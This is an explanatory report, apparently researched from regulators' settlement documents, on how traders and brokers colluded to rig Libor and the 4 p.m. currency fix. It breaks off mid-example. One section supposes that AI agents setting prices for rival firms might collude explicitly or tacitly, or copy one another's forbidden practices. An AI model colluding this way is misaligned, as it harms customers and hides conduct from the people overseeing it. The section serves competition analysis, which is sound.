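# How Collusion Spread Among Banks in the Libor and Currency Rigging Cases, and What It Suggests About AI Agents

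## What was rigged, and what counts as collusion?

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was for about three decades the most widely used benchmark for short-term interest rates. A benchmark is a published rate or price that contracts use to set what one side owes the other. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported what it would cost them to borrow from other banks, and Libor was the average of their answers after the highest and lowest were dropped. Between about 2005 and 2013, traders at rival banks helped one another move Libor, its euro counterpart Euribor, and the 4 p.m. "fix", an exchange rate calculated from currency trades around that hour in London. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* puts the fines over Libor at more than $9 billion. In 2015, five banks pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the currency markets. The last Libor rates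 ended in 2024, but Euribor is still in use, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), a legal bulletin.

These banks were competitors and had reason to profit at one another's expense. The cases raise the questions of how their traders came to cooperate instead, and how the habit spread from one desk to another. Competition authorities have begun to ask similar questions about AI agents.

### What Libor was for

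Libor began in the 1980s as a standard figure for adjusting the variable interest rates on loans that groups of banks made jointly to large borrowers. A borrower might pay two percentage points above six-month Libor, so that when the banks' own funding became more expensive, they could pass the cost on. Libor was later used to set rates on mortgages, student loans and credit cards as well.

Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the movement of something else, also came to use Libor, and they soon far outgrew the loans. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the official British inquiry into the benchmark, estimated that about $300 trillion of contracts referred to Libor. Jointly made loans accounted for roughly $10 trillion of that, and interest rate swaps for between $165 trillion and $230 trillion. The total is uncertain, and other estimates ran as high as $800 trillion,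 but on any of these figures the loans Libor was created for had become a small part of its use.

In a simple interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a floating rate, typically Libor, on the same sum. The sum never changes hands. On each settlement date, the party that owes more pays the difference. Suppose a trader has swaps on $10 billion, pays a fixed 4% and receives three-month Libor. If Libor comes out at 4.00%, nobody owes anything. If it comes out at 4.01%, the trader's bank receives 0.01% of $10 billion for a quarter of a year, which is $250,000. A hundredth of a percentage point is called a basis point, the unit traders use for interest rates.

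Some positions were far larger. In March 2008, a trader told a colleague that one basis point on three-month yen Libor would be worth $2 million on a particular day, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which the Swiss bank UBS accepted as true in its settlement. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to swaps on about $80 billion. Any gain for the trader's bank was an equal loss for the other side of the contract.

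### A question with no recorded answer

Between 11:00 and 11:10 each morning in London, a submitter at every panel bank sent in the bank's figures. For each currency and borrowing period, the submitter had to state the rate at which the bank could borrow if it asked other banks for offers and accepted them, in a reasonable market size, just before 11:00.

The question is hypothetical, so the bank need not have borrowed anything that week. Leggatt (2025) explained for the UK Supreme Court, in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, that even in a busy market there was seldom one right answer, because offers changed from minute to minute and differed between lenders and loan sizes. The submitter also had to judge what counted as a "reasonable market size". When the market was quiet there might be no offers at all, and the submitter had to form an opinion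 from the bank's last borrowings, prices in neighbouring markets, or what brokers thought Libor would be that day.

HM Treasury's review found that in 2011 banks traded very little with each other in many of the currencies and borrowing periods for which Libor existed. Banks had turned to other sources of money after the 2008 crisis, so a small and shrinking market determined the payments on contracts worth many times as much.

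The submitter therefore usually had a range of defensible figures to choose from. In Britain, the dispute over whether a bank could lawfully pick the one that suited its trades ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions. An exchange at UBS in March 2007 gives an idea of how wide the range seemed to a submitter. A trader wanted a low three-month yen figure. The submitter replied that 0.69% would be "our unbiased contribution" and refused to go seven basis points "away from the truth" for fear of getting UBS banned. The submitter then sent in 0.67%, which no outsider could have told from an honest opinion.

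Libor's formal safeguards required banks to submit their figures without reference to one another's. In June 2008 the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran Libor, made clear that the staff who managed a bank's cash should decide its submission, without considering the bank's derivatives. At UBS, however, derivatives traders made the Libor submissions themselves until September 2009. In its *Final Notice* (2012) to the bank, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, called this combination of roles a fundamental flaw.

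Banks also had a reason unrelated to trading to misstate the figure. Each panel bank's submission was published daily under its name, and a high one could suggest that other banks considered it risky. During the financial crisis, some banks deliberately understated their borrowing costs to avoid giving that impression, a practice known as lowballing. Lowballing always pushed submissions down, whereas a trader might want a higher rate on Monday and a lower one on Thursday, depending on which contracts were due. These changes in direction made trading-driven manipulation much harder to detect.

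### What trimming did and did not prevent

The way Libor was calculated gave some protection against a rogue figure. Thomson Reuters used a trimmed mean, which meant it ranked the banks' submissions, discarded the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest. Even if a bank's extreme figure was discarded, it could still move the average by changing which other submissions were kept.

Suppose sixteen banks submit 50, 51, 52 and so on up to 65 basis points. Thomson Reuters discards the four lowest figures (50 to 53) and the four highest (62 to 65), and the remaining eight average 57.5. Now suppose the bank that would honestly have submitted 58 submits 50 instead. Thomson Reuters discards the false figure, but 53 is no longer among the four lowest, so it now counts toward the average. With 53 in place of 58, the average falls by five eighths of a basis point.

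| Banks that submit 50 instead of their honest figure | Figures that enter the average | Published rate | Fall | Value on a $10 billion three-month position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 to 61 | 57.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank at 58 | 53 to 57, 59 to 61 | 56.875 | 0.625 | $156,250 |
| The banks at 58, 59 and 60 | 51 to 57, 61 | 54.875 | 2.625 | $656,250 |

Three banks acting together move the rate a little over four times as far as one bank does. Part of this is because they started at different levels, and a bank at 60 has further to fall than a bank at 58. Acting alone on different days, the three would have moved the rate by 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 basis points, or 2.25 in total. Together they move it by 2.625, because each false figure pushes the cut-off further down the list and brings a lower number into the average than the one before.

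Traders had a second reason to want help, and for some it must have been the stronger one. The bank whose honest answer is 50 is already in the lowest quarter of submissions, which is discarded, so submitting 40 or even 10 would not change the published rate. A trader at that bank who needs a lower Libor can get help only from a rival bank.

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, took the banks' actual three-month submissions from January 2005 to June 2012 and recalculated each day's rate as if the lowest bank had matched the highest. This moved dollar Libor by 0.45 basis points on average. With two banks switching, the average was 0.94, and with three it was 1.50. Three banks together could move Euribor, which had more than forty banks on its panel, by only about half a basis point.

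These averages combine two very different periods. Before July 2007, the banks' dollar submissions lay close together, and three banks could have moved the rate by only 0.16 basis points. During the crisis, from July 2007 on, opinions of the banks diverged, and the same three could have moved it by 2.15 basis points, roughly thirteen times as much. Eisl and his co-authors measure only how far banks could have moved Libor, not whether any of them did.

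Traders asked for favorable figures even when the gain was small. Leggatt describes how, in November 2005, a supervisor of derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank asked for a higher one-month dollar figure because the desk was due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter sent 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven figures that counted that day were all 4.29%, so Libor came out at 4.29063%, about a sixteenth of a basis point higher. On $15 billion for one month, that was worth around $8,000. A bank acting alone in a calm market could evidently move Libor very little, which gave a trader with a large position a reason to seek help from other banks on the panel.

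### Collusion with and without words

A trader who asks his own bank's submitter for a lower figure may be cheating whoever is on the other side of his swaps, but he isn't colluding, because no competitor is involved. Collusion begins when the request reaches another bank, either directly or through an interdealer broker, who arranges trades between banks and passes on market information.

Economists distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to coordinate at other people's expense. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its own. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, point out that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. It is called collusion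 because prices may end up where a cartel would have set them. The Libor requests between banks were explicit, because one person wrote to or telephoned another and asked.

Each member of a cartel can gain by cheating on the others, so an agreement alone does not keep the cartel together. The standard explanation of how cartels last is a repeated pricing game.

Let *n* firms sell an identical product at the same cost. If they all keep the price high they share a total profit of π in each period, so each earns π/*n*. A firm that undercuts the rest by a penny takes all the customers and very nearly the whole of π, but only once. From the next period on the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. Now let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a firm places today on one dollar of next period's profit. Keeping to the high price is worth

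(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (*n*(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth π. The firm keeps to the high price if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With two sellers the threshold is 0.5. If the total profit is $100 a period, each firm earns $50 by cooperating and can gain an extra $50 by cheating, but it then loses $50 in every later period. Cheating is worthwhile only if the firm values next period's dollar at less than fifty cents. With eight sellers the threshold is 0.875, because each firm earns only $12.50 by cooperating and can gain an extra $87.50 by cheating, then loses only $12.50 in every later period. Large cartels are usually thought to be fragile because each member has more to gain from cheating and less to lose afterwards.

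The model assumes that the other firms notice cheating at once and retaliate, but both assumptions can fail. The threat of retaliation works only if it would cost the cheat more than cheating brings in, and if carrying it out is in the other firms' interest. Ivaldi and colleagues also concede that theory can identify which arrangements would last once in place, but explains little about how a particular industry settles on one. That limit matters more for the history of Libor.

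It also fits Libor imperfectly. Panel banks were not selling a common product at a common price, and they had no shared profit to divide. One trader wanted the rate up on a day when another wanted it down. But they could trade favours, exchanging a helpful submission today for one next month. The temptation was to accept a favour and then not return it. That is a different calculation, but it also weighs a gain now against lost cooperation later.

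Libor was a promising place for such an exchange for two reasons. First, it was set every working day, and the "period" in the formula is the time it takes the others to notice and react. A firm loses almost nothing by waiting one day for its money, so δ was very close to 1 as far as interest is concerned. Second, Thomson Reuters published each bank's submission under the bank's name by about 11:30 each morning, so a trader who had been promised a low figure could check that same morning whether it had gone in. But traders change jobs, and some get caught. A trader who doubts that the other person will still be at that desk next month has a much lower δ than the interest rate would suggest.

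### Norms and contagion

In the pricing game, each firm is a single calculating actor. But inside a bank, people often do something because the people around them do it. A misconduct norm is a shared expectation within a group that a forbidden practice is normal and that members will take part in it or tolerate it. The UBS settlement contains a clear example. Early in 2007, the bank's existing yen submitter, who was also a manager and a derivatives trader, trained a new one to base each day's submission mainly on what the bank's own traders had asked for. The newcomer followed this instruction for more than two years as a normal part of the job, and nothing in the record suggests that they weighed the pros and cons each morning.

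Contagion is the spread of a practice in which one person adopts it because another did. If ten banks start to misreport in the same month, each may have learned it from another, or all ten may have responded separately to the same temptation. The second explanation could well account for lowballing. Once investors took a high submission as a sign of trouble, every bank on the panel had a motive to lower its figure, and none needed to get the idea from a rival. The UBS training is different because we can identify who taught whom. A rise in the number of offenders is not enough to show contagion, which generally also requires evidence that the parties were in contact and that events happened in the right order.

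### The same terms applied to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often exchanging messages with people or other agents. The definition in the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* is broader and would include other kinds of software, but it is also based on a degree of autonomy, the use of tools and the pursuit of goals.

Airlines, hotels and shops have used software to set prices for decades, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026). With agents, a firm can state a goal in ordinary language and leave the method open. For that reason, *Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, puts collusion first among the antitrust risks. Cooperating with rivals may be one way to carry out an instruction to raise profits, even if the instruction does not mention them.

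The inequality above applies to any sellers, human or not, who meet repeatedly, can observe one another's prices and give enough weight to later profits. AI agents that trade or set prices for competing firms could meet all of these conditions, and might interact many times an hour. If they can also message one another, they could collude explicitly. Norms are harder to apply to AI agents, because it is doubtful that software has expectations in the sense that traders on a desk do. But an experimenter can still observe whether agents go along with a forbidden practice that other agents have already adopted, and whether they report it.

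Contagion among agents means that one agent's output becomes part of another's input and changes what the second agent does. The difficulty with lowballing also arises here, and is greater, because two agents that run on the same underlying model are in most respects the same program and may misbehave in the same way without any contact.

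## How did traders at rival banks come to help one another move Libor?

The fullest record of rival banks cooperating over Libor concerns the yen between 2006 and 2009. Most of it involves one UBS trader, who joined the bank's Tokyo office in July 2006. Within about six months he was asking UBS's submitters, interdealer brokers and traders at competing banks for help. For yen Libor, the FSA counted more than 800 documented requests to UBS's submitters, more than 1,000 to 11 brokers at six firms, and more than 80 aimed at four other banks.

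In these totals, the FSA counted one message asking for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate as two requests, and it could not count spoken requests. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, counted in much the same way. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* reports about 2,000 written requests on roughly 570 days, or about three quarters of the days on which UBS submitted yen figures in the period.

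Nearly all of the evidence comes from settlements. UBS, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and two London broker firms, ICAP Europe and Martin Brokers, each settled with the FSA, which became the Financial Conduct Authority in April 2013. UBS settled with the CFTC without admitting or denying the findings, except those it admitted to the US Department of Justice or other authorities. The regulators found that firms had broken rules, but did not decide whether any individual was guilty of a crime.

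Criminologists have divided this kind of rigging into four stages: traders take positions and look for people who could help, recruit them, move the rate, and then reward the helpers and ask again. The yen case can be described in that order, although events didn't always follow it.

### The position

Yen Libor barely moved between 2000 and 2006, and few traders specialised in yen. According to the CFTC, the UBS trader changed that market by trading in enormous volumes. At his peak, UBS let him run positions that gained or lost $2 million to $3 million for each basis point of movement. He made the bank about $40 million in 2007, $80 million in 2008 and $116 million in the first nine months of 2009.

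Positions of that size made even a tenth of a basis point's move in Libor worth asking for. His trading volume also gave him power over brokers, who earned commission on trades. The FSA found that UBS supplied on average 22% of the revenue of ICAP's yen derivatives desk, and the trader personally about 12%. He also took the other side of trades that ICAP's other clients wanted to make, so without him the desk would have lost commissions from them too.

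The practice predated him. The US Department of Justice traced it at UBS to at least 2002, when a submitter occasionally followed a supervisor's instructions, and the CFTC quotes a request that another UBS trader made in November 2005. The requests became far more frequent after he arrived. He began making them while he was still on probation and not allowed to trade without supervision.

### His own bank's submitters

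Requests inside UBS were usually a few words long. On 24 January 2007, the trader asked a manager who oversaw the yen submissions to keep the three-month and six-month figures up. "Standing order, sir," the manager replied. Over the next few months, the trader asked for a low three-month figure at least 27 times. The submitters agreed every time except once, when they didn't answer.

But the submitters also traded yen derivatives, and sometimes stood to lose from the figure he wanted. On the day of the "standing order", one complained that two traders were asking for opposite things.

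On 23 February 2007 the UBS trader wanted a low six-month rate, but the submitter held a contract on 50 billion yen that would pay more if the rate came out high. To resolve this, the trader offered to take over the contract at 0.70125%, slightly above the 0.70% at which he hoped to sell it on. The difference, an eighth of a basis point on 50 billion yen for half a year, comes to a little over 300,000 yen, or less than $3,000. The submitter told him not to worry about it, but he insisted. A low rate would then cost the submitter nothing, and the submitter agreed, writing, "Low fixing it is then."

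### The brokers

UBS's submitters could change only one of the sixteen figures. Brokers talked to many of the panel banks every morning, and some sent these banks a "run-through", a list of the Libor rates the broker expected. Submitters relied on these lists more during the financial crisis, when they had few real loans to go by.

At ICAP the collusion grew out of an ordinary service. The UBS trader used to ask two brokers on the yen derivatives desk to get a Libor forecast from a colleague on the cash desk, who wrote the run-through. When Libor began to move against the trader's positions around September 2006, he and one of the brokers decided to ask the colleague to influence the rate as well as forecast it. The colleague, who called himself "Mr Libor", had close contacts among the submitters.

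According to the FSA, he helped at first in return for meals, champagne, a share of some commissions, and one trade that the UBS trader made with a client of his at a favourable price. By April 2007 he wanted regular money. He complained that he was getting "the drib and drabs", and warned that without proper pay there would be "no more mr libor". The other two brokers then arranged a bonus of £5,000 a quarter, which he received from June 2007 to September 2009. UBS funded the bonus by paying a broker firm an extra £15,000 a quarter, for at least 18 months, for what the brokers called a "fixing service".

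A colleague used the payment to put pressure on him. When he suggested 0.86% for the six-month rate on 28 June 2007, the colleague told him that "the carrot might go" if he kept ignoring the trader's wishes. He then sent out a revised list with 0.865%.

It is hard to tell how often the lists were false. The UBS trader's manager later estimated that, during six months of 2007, they tried this every day and succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. The broker admitted to only a limited number of occasions, always within what he considered a reasonable range. The FSA concluded that there were at least 20 such occasions. The Department of Justice compared the suggestions of a broker, apparently the same man, with one bank's submissions. On 308 of the 523 trading days in 2008 and 2009, they matched at all eight maturities. The matches show how much that bank relied on the broker, but most of the suggestions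 it copied may have been honest.

The four stages fit some of the brokers' methods poorly. A submitter who copied a skewed list had not joined the collusion, and may not have known that UBS was behind the number. The same is true of submitters misled by "spoof" orders, in which a broker called out offers of cash that nobody had made. On 3 September 2008 a Martins broker shouted offers at 0.88% to a submitter who, he said, tended to set Libor where he offered. That bank submitted 0.88%. The thousand or so requests to brokers therefore can't all be counted as cooperation between banks, because in many of them the brokers' job was to deceive the other banks.

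Brokers also asked submitters for favours. On 25 February 2009 the UBS trader wanted a lower three-month rate, and three banks lowered their figures after calls from Martin Brokers. The broker told one submitter that he would get a big trade out of it. He told another that a client had rescued him from a costly mistake and deserved a favour in return, which the FSA thought he had made up. A colleague called the third bank. The FSA gives each bank's submission and rank, so we can work out what the favours achieved. Only the figures ranked fifth to twelfth counted towards the rate.

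| Bank | Day before | 25 February | Rank, highest first | Likely effect on Libor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel Bank 2 | 0.65% | 0.64% | 4th, then joint 7th | Lowered it |
| Panel Bank 3 | 0.68% | 0.67% | 3rd both days | None |
| Panel Bank 5 | 0.60% | 0.58% | 15th both days | Probably none |

Only the first bank's figure moved from the discarded group into the average. The other two banks did as the broker asked, but one's figure remained among the highest and the other's among the lowest.

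Brokers often did less than the trader asked. He made at least 600 requests to Martins, which usually did not act on them, and at least 330 to ICAP, which often did. A broker whose suggestions were too far from the market lost credibility. On 31 October 2008, at the trader's request, a Martins broker suggested that one-month Libor would drop by about 18 basis points, when its average daily movement over the past year had been 0.9. One submitter replied that three to five was more realistic, and the rate fell by 5.5.

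The trader kept his largest rewards for the days that mattered most to him. On 18 September 2008 he told a Martins broker that he would do a deal worth $50,000 or even $100,000 in commission if the six-month rate did not rise. The broker asked a submitter at another bank for a low figure. The next day he collected his reward by arranging for UBS to enter a swap with RBS and immediately reverse it. In this arrangement, known as a wash trade, the two trades cancelled out, so neither bank gained or lost on the swap itself, but the broker could charge commission on both. An ordinary trade earned the Martins desk £490 on average, while a wash trade earned it from about £6,000 to almost £30,000.

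The FSA's notice on UBS puts the fees from nine such trades at more than £170,000, and its later notice on Martins puts them at £258,151. The larger figure may include commission from the other banks involved.

RBS's trader had little to gain on the day, though the broker offered to send lunch for his whole desk. But he went on to make at least 30 wash trades in a year, and the FSA concluded that he did so to build influence with brokers. He used that influence on 26 June 2009, when he asked a broker what the UBS trader wanted that day. The broker said the UBS trader wanted slightly lower one-month and three-month rates and an unchanged six-month rate. The RBS trader said he wanted the rates lower. The broker promised to work on it, and later reported that his team had spoken to at least four banks. Brokers evidently sold the same service to clients who wanted different rates.

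### Favours between banks

In January 2007 the UBS trader also began writing directly to derivatives traders at other panel banks, who could pass his requests on to their own submitters. He started with people he knew. The CFTC found that he "cultivated prior working relationships and friendships" at four or more banks.

He offered favours in return from his first approaches. On 19 January 2007 he told a trader at another bank that he had "absolutely massive" three-month positions, asked for a high figure, and promised to return the favour, since UBS's submitters were "pretty accommodating". He could thus exchange his influence over his own bank's submission for help from traders elsewhere, and on several occasions he passed other banks' requests to UBS's submitters. In April a trader at a different bank told him that his submitters would oblige, and added "u owe me".

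These favours were often cheap, because a submitter whose bank had no money at stake in that day's rate lost no money by shading the figure. In July 2007, a broker called one submitter on the UBS trader's behalf. The submitter said that it made no difference to him and agreed to the figure. He asked only that the trader be told who had helped, because he expected a favour in return.

When a helper's own position pointed the other way, a promise to return the favour might not be enough. The UBS trader then used a method he also used with his own submitters, a trade that gave both sides an interest in the same outcome. The FSA calls these facilitation trades. One side of a swap gains what the other loses, but a trader with a very large position can pass part of it to a helper and still profit from the rest. Suppose he gains $2 million for each basis point that Libor rises, and passes a tenth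 of that exposure to a trader at another bank. If the other bank's help lifts Libor by a quarter of a basis point, he makes $450,000 and his helper makes $50,000, which neither would have made without that help.

A facilitation trade also meant that the helper didn't have to trust the UBS trader to return the favour. In late June 2009, the UBS trader stood to gain or lose $2 million for each basis point move in a single day's six-month rate. He made such a trade with a trader at another panel bank, which then raised its submission.

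The direct requests are the clearest evidence of collusion, but their effect is the hardest to establish. In its 2013 case against RBS, the CFTC found that RBS traders had worked with the UBS trader on yen Libor. The FSA could not determine whether RBS's submitters acted on most of the yen requests they received from outside the bank.

### "Operation 6m"

In the summer of 2009, the UBS trader used all these people at once. He needed the six-month yen rate to stay high through July and fall steeply after 10 August. He named the plan "operation 6m" in a chat with a broker on 24 June.

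The UBS trader explained the plan to a trader at a second bank on 6 July. Eight days later he confirmed that UBS and a third bank would both move from the top of the panel to the bottom at the end of the month, and he asked the trader to keep the second bank's six-month figure high until then. The trader agreed and said this suited him too. The UBS trader also made 39 requests to one broker in July and at least 43 to another before he went on holiday on 3 August.

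A broker warned the UBS trader that it would look "v fishy" if UBS dropped its figure sharply on 11 August and two other banks followed. The trader replied that he would stagger the drops, with the three banks taking turns to move five basis points at a time. The broker thought this was sensible. At the end of July, the broker remarked that a trader at a fourth bank was betting on a higher rate, and that the "three muscateers" could do him a fair bit of damage. In April 2007, a colleague of that trader had got the fourth bank's submitters to help the UBS trader.

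UBS began to lower its submission on 27 July, by one or two basis points every few working days. A junior colleague took over while the UBS trader was on holiday. On 7 August the colleague asked whether the trader would prefer "small drops" at first and a big one the following Tuesday, since a large fall too soon would hurt a position due on 10 August. A manager had already approved the small drops. By 28 August UBS had lowered its submission from 0.72% to 0.60%.

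UBS's submission was one of sixteen, so its fall of twelve basis points does not show how far the three banks moved Libor itself. The CFTC found only that UBS's attempts to manipulate yen Libor succeeded "at times".

The campaign fits the four stages fairly well, with a position first, then partners, then the staggered drops. But the reward often came out of order. "Mr Libor" received his £5,000 every quarter whether or not there was a campaign on, the broker in September 2008 was told what he would be paid before he made any calls, and a facilitation trade recruits and rewards the helper in the same step. By 2009 the UBS trader had little recruiting left to do, because he was drawing on relationships that he had been paying for, in one form or another, for more than two years.

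### Who knew at UBS

About 40 people at UBS were directly involved in improper requests across all the benchmarks the FSA examined, and 11 of them were managers. At least two more managers and five senior managers knew that submissions were serving the bank's trading positions. At least 70 other people were included in the chats and group emails where this was discussed. Some of them may not have read or understood the messages, but the writers evidently did not expect anyone in the group to object. In June 2009, after one submitter invited requests for Euribor in a chat with 58 participants, a manager privately told him to be careful.

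The US Department of Justice found that the UBS trader commonly announced at the yen desk's morning meeting which way he meant to push Libor that day. According to the CFTC, nobody who knew reported it to the bank's compliance or legal staff. Brokers kept quiet to protect their business. One ICAP manager said that a broker "known as a grass [informer] to traders" would soon find few people willing to talk to him.

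People at the trader's own bank were not always more loyal to him than people at rival banks. By July 2009 he had fallen out with the manager who had once given him a "standing order". That month the manager had UBS cut its submission to a similar Tokyo benchmark by four basis points, just to damage the trader's positions. The trader complained about it to a friend at a rival bank.

He left UBS in September 2009 after a dispute over pay. The junior trader who took over his positions felt under pressure to keep using the brokers, and did so until January 2010. ICAP and Martins kept helping because the positions could still bring them business.

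### Could one bank have done it alone?

A bank could move Libor to a degree without help from its rivals. InvestmentNews' *Collusion illusion* (2012), a Bloomberg report on the scandal, quotes Andrew Verstein, then a lecturer at Yale Law School, as saying "No conspiracy is required." He estimated that at least three quarters of the banks on a panel could shift the average in the direction they wanted, even though the highest and lowest submissions were dropped. Eisl and colleagues calculated that a single bank could move Australian dollar Libor, which had only seven banks on its panel, by 1.13 basis points on average.

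UBS's managers made a similar estimate for the yen. In December 2007 the bank stood to gain or lose $2 million for each basis point the three-month rate moved, but its own submission was in the lowest quarter of the panel. One manager wrote to a more senior one that moving the submission to the middle of the panel would be worth $500,000, which implies that UBS alone would shift Libor by a quarter of a basis point. On the day that mattered for its position, UBS raised its submission by two basis points, enough to enter the average. The next day it lowered the submission by ten.

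Outsiders seem to have mattered much less at Barclays, which settled its Libor case in 2012. Of 173 emails asking its submitters for a particular dollar figure, only 11 came from other firms. At UBS, more than half of the documented yen requests went to people outside the bank. The comparison is rough, because the Barclays figure covers only requests its submitters received, while the UBS total includes those its traders sent out. Still, the UBS trader could usually get the figure he wanted from his own bank by asking, and he also spent three years and a good deal of money getting the figures he wanted from other banks. He had $2 million at stake on each basis point, so moving Libor another quarter of a basis point was worth $500,000 to him.

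## How did currency dealers at rival banks keep one another loyal?

The UBS yen trader paid for much of the help he got, in commissions, bonuses and shares of his trades. The currency dealers who tried to move the 4 p.m. fix rewarded one another mostly with information. Each told dealers at rival banks what his own clients were about to buy or sell, and had to trust them not to use it against him.

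The CFTC (2014) fined Citibank, JPMorgan, RBS, UBS and HSBC a total of $1.475 billion for attempting to manipulate the fix and other currency benchmarks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the same five banks £1.1 billion. UBS had been the first to report the conduct. Barclays settled in May 2015 for $400 million, and the CFTC (2015) said the amount partly reflected the bank's failure to settle earlier. The conduct ran from 2009 to 2012, so some of it happened while regulators were investigating Libor. All six orders are settlements, and in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three currency dealers of conspiring to fix prices.

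### What a dealer gains from the fix

Pension funds and asset managers use the 4 p.m. rate to value their foreign investments, and many leave orders with a bank to buy or sell currency at that rate. The bank accepts the orders before anyone knows the rate. The FCA, formerly the FSA, said in its 2014 notice to UBS that the bank charges no commission on them. The bank itself trades with the client, and makes or loses money on the difference between the 4 p.m. rate and the price its dealer gets in the market.

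For the major currencies, WM/Reuters calculated the fix from one minute of trading on an electronic platform, starting 30 seconds before 4 p.m. It set the rate midway between the median bid and the median offer. According to the CFTC's 2015 order *In the Matter of Barclays Bank PLC*, every trade counted equally in the calculation, whatever its size. But a very large trade could use up the best available prices and so change the price of the trades that followed.

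Suppose a bank's clients want to sell £400 million for dollars at the fix. The dealer starts selling pounds before 4 p.m., at $1.6020 each. His selling pushes the rate steadily down to $1.6000, so he gets $1.6010 on average. If the fix is $1.6000, he has received $640.4 million and owes his clients $640.0 million, so the bank makes $400,000. The clients get $800,000 less than they would have at $1.6020.

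The dealer can also sell more than his clients ordered, which the FCA calls overselling. Selling an extra £100 million at $1.6010 earns him another $100,000 if he can buy it back at $1.6000. But if large buyers push the fix up to $1.6020, he loses $400,000 on the clients' order alone.

A currency dealer had to trade real money, whereas a Libor submitter only had to type a number. Other banks' orders could cancel out the dealer's own, so he had good reason to want to know what they were. Dealers who learned that they were all selling could sell together, and some also traded before the fix with outsiders who wanted to buy, so that the outsiders' orders never reached the one-minute window. Dealers called this "clearing the decks". Others collected extra orders in the same direction, known as "building", or passed their orders to a single dealer, known as "giving you the ammo". A single dealer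 could time the orders better than several people acting separately.

In one Australian dollar fix, a dealer with 50 million to buy took over orders for 60 million and 25 million from two others. He was soon buying 220 million, so he must have found the remaining 85 million elsewhere. The two dealers presumably gave him their orders at the fix rate, which would have left them with no risk and no profit. One wished him good luck, and the other told him to "ramp it", meaning drive the price up.

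### Admitting a fourth dealer

The dealers talked in chat rooms on their trading terminals, often with several open at once. Messaging rivals was common and not improper in itself. Some rooms stayed open for months, and members could not let anyone in without showing him the whole earlier conversation.

Some groups, with names such as "the A-team" and "1 team, 1 dream", admitted members by invitation only. Some members were friends or fellow commuters. The European Commission fined five banks €1.07 billion over two currency cartels, according to DW's *EU fines five banks €1 billion* (2019). One of the chat rooms was called "Essex Express 'n the Jimmy" because all its members except James lived in Essex and met on the train to London, according to *Forex*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

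The CFTC's *Examples of Misconduct in Private Chat Rooms*, a selection of transcripts, includes a discussion among dealers at Citibank, JPMorgan and UBS about whether to admit a dealer from Barclays to their chat room.

The UBS dealer, who knew the candidate best, asked whether the others were happy to go on sharing information and risk as before. One of them replied that if the UBS dealer thought they would have to adjust this, the candidate shouldn't be in the chat. They evidently didn't want a member who would be told less than the rest.

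Another dealer said that he trusted the UBS dealer "implicitly" and would go by his judgement, but he wanted to know whether the newcomer would tell the rest of his desk or, worse, his bank's New York office. The secrecy was partly commercial, because information about an order is worth less once more people are trading on it. The dealer who had spoken first did not want "other numpty's in mkt to know". Some dealers also used code words to get past their banks' compliance monitoring.

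He then asked whether the candidate would "protect us like we protect each other against our own branches", and gave an example. If the others were buying a currency and his own New York office was selling it, he would tell them. They could then wait for the price to fall and save money at his employer's expense, because his New York colleagues would find fewer buyers.

The UBS dealer worried instead that the candidate would "never tell us when at risk". A dealer who admits he will lose money if the price falls gives everyone listening a chance to trade against him. If three members made such admissions and the fourth did not, the fourth could use them against the others, who would have no such admission to use against him.

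The dealers let the newcomer in anyway, on a "1 month trial", after discussing whether he would "add huge value to this cartell". One of them warned him to "sleep with one eye open at night" if he messed it up, which the CFTC presumes was a joke. The orders he could bring apparently mattered more to them than their doubt about whether he would be as open as the others. Even a trial was risky, because a dealer who failed it would already have read everything the others wrote in that time. That may be why they questioned his sponsor so closely first.

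Stenfors and Muchimba (2022), in *The Anatomy of Three Scandals*, compare how such rules develop to a playground game. A child asks to join, learns the rules, helps to change them, and later recites them to the next child as if they had always existed. They contrast this with the economist Gary Becker's view that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance of punishment. The playground comparison fits the three dealers, who spoke easily of how "we" protect each other. But they were also calculating, and most of their conversation was about what the newcomer would bring and what he might give away.

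Dealers could usually be loyal to the group without hurting their own bank's profits. After one fix, four dealers compared what they called their scores, and each claimed to have made between $60,000 and $220,000. The money went to their employers. When another office of the same bank was trading in the opposite direction, however, the dealers put the group first.

### One afternoon in sterling

The CFTC's most detailed example involves an HSBC dealer who had a large order to sell pounds for dollars at the fix. The CFTC replaced the other banks' names with letters.

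At 3:25 p.m. the HSBC dealer told a dealer at Bank W that he had "400 odd" million to sell, and the Bank W dealer replied that Bank W had 150 million. The HSBC dealer had heard that a second Bank W dealer was also selling. The first Bank W dealer explained that this was the same order, which kept the HSBC dealer from counting it twice.

Three minutes later, in another room, he told a dealer at Bank V that he was selling about 300 million. He may have sold 100 million in the meantime or told the two men different things, and the Bank V dealer could hardly have known which. He also asked the Bank V dealer to find out who else was selling. That dealer had 83 million of his own, and later passed on a rumour that somebody had 170 million. Dealers at Bank W had announced an order of the same size a minute or so earlier, so the rumour may have been about that order.

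At 3:38 the HSBC dealer said in five chat rooms at once that he was selling a "good amount" at the fix. In one of them, a dealer at another bank had just suggested letting the rate rise before pushing it down.

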